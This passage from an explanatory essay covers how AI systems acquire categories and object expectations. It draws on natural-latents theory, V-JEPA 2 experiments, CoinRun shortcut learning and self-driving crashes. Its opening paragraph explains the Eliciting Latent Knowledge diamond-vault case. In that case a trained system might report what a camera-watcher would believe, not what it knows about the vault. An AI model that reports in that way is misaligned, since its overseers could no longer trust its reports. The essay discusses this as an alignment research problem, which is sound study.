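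Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the danger in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People check on the diamond through a camera, but a thief could take it and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's model might contain the information that the diamond is gone, and we would like to train the system to report this. But people can judge its answers only when they know the truth themselves. On those examples, a system that reports what is in the vault gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe. As in CoinRun, training doesn't determine which of the two systems we get.

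There may be reasons to expect different learners to arrive at similar categories. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when this must happen in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*. A latent is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly, such as whether a jar contains fresh or salt water. Suppose we observe several parts of the world, *X*₁ to *X*<sub>n</sub>. A latent *L* is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

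- Mediation: once we know *L*, the parts give no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: we can work out *L* even if we leave out any one of the parts.

Say we test three samples from the jar, each test is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. If fresh and salt water were equally likely at the start and the first two tests agree, the probability that they are right is

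0.99² / (0.99² + 0.01²) ≈ 99.99%

They disagree about 2% of the time, so the redundancy is only approximate. It exists because any portion of a substance is the same stuff. Objects can meet the conditions differently. For example, a cup is cohesive, so we can locate it from either its rim or its handle.

Suppose a second model makes the same predictions about the samples and has its own latent, *M*, which also meets the mediation condition. In the simplest case, there are two parts, and each alone determines *L*. If *L* could still vary once we knew *M*, the two parts would vary together, because each part determines it. But the parts are independent once we know *M*, so *M* must determine *L*. We can therefore, in principle, translate the first model's category into the second model, whatever else the second model contains. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the conditions hold approximately,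 so does this result.

In *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) argued that an earlier version of this research programme had little experimental support and that its theorems did not establish its main claims. The newer theorem is more precise, but it assumes that the two models make the same predictions. People and V-JEPA 2 make different predictions about a ball that has just gone out of sight, so the theorem does not guarantee a translation between them.

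Even when a translation exists, it is hard to find if the network spreads its information as widely as V-JEPA 2 does. Some of our categories may also not meet the conditions. For example, whether a squashed clay figure is still the same thing depends on whether we care about the figure or the clay, and data about clay cannot settle that.

### When a built-in assumption is wrong

If we build our categories into a system because we can't count on it to learn them, we risk building in assumptions that are wrong and hard to correct.

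As an invented example based on the Tempe crash, suppose software initially gives a 99.9% probability that a road user in a lane will travel along it, or odds of 999 to 1. It then detects the road user moving sideways, and each such observation is ten times as likely if the person is crossing. After three observations, the odds are 999 to 1,000, or about even. But if the initial probability is 100%, no number of observations will change the prediction. The prediction also stays the same if the software discards its earlier observations each time the road user's label changes, because it never accumulates enough of them.

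Learned expectations can be as hard to change as innate ones, as with those of the V-JEPA 2 network trained on containers. Contrary experience didn't change the chicks' bias either. A designer might not be able to correct such a bias through experience alone.

Keeping an expectation is sometimes useful, however. If a sensor fails for half a second, a car should still assume that the cyclist ahead is there. The difficulty is to make an expectation that persists when evidence is missing but changes when evidence contradicts it. Xie and Alanwar trained another version of V-JEPA 2 on ordinary video, hiding blocks from partway through each clip to its end. This version kept predicting a hidden ball in scenes where the ball later came back into view. In scenes where the last frames showed that the ball was gone, the share in which the model favoured the ball fell to 5% within 0.8 seconds of the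 disappearance. A model can therefore revise an expectation of permanence, at least in simple animations.

### Building in, training for and testing for

Whether to build these abilities in or train for them depends partly on how specific the assumption is. Uber's later rule, that a thing keeps its history when its label changes, is general and hard to object to. The assumption that a bicycle in a lane will follow the lane is much narrower, and cyclists often break it. It seems reasonable to build in the first and let a system learn the second from data, allowing for some chance that it is wrong.

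Training can work well if the examples distinguish the intended rule from shortcuts. In CoinRun, moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. But designers have to think of the shortcut first. When Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor on clips of hands that either had held a coin or never had, the predictor seemed to learn that any hand that had once held a coin would reveal one. It predicted a coin in 75% of the events where the coin was still inside, and in every event where someone had removed it. The problem disappeared after they included clips of coins being removed, although they also changed other parts of the training.

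Designers therefore need tests whichever method they use, and ordinary driving is a slow test. Cruise estimated that the same fault could again cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the true rate is one in 100 million miles, the chance of seeing no such collision in *N* million miles is *e*<sup>−*N*/100</sup>. This chance doesn't fall to 5% until about 300 million miles, well beyond the 170 million in Waymo's data.

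Tests aimed at a particular ability are much quicker. The researchers found the problem in Pong by reading the agent's rules and could confirm it by hiding the opponent. But such tests must measure the right thing, because on the benchmarks for video models, training on objects that teleport also improved a network's score.

The fourth premise omits the option of keeping a system away from situations it can't handle. Waymo did this when it restricted driving in areas likely to flood. This is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on recognising those situations in advance, and nobody at Cruise had planned for a person thrown under the car by another driver.

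Testing whether a car keeps track of things, though, can be simple. Engineers could replay the Tempe recording while randomly switching the woman's label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". If the software tracks her as one continuing thing, its estimates of her position and speed should hardly change when the label does.
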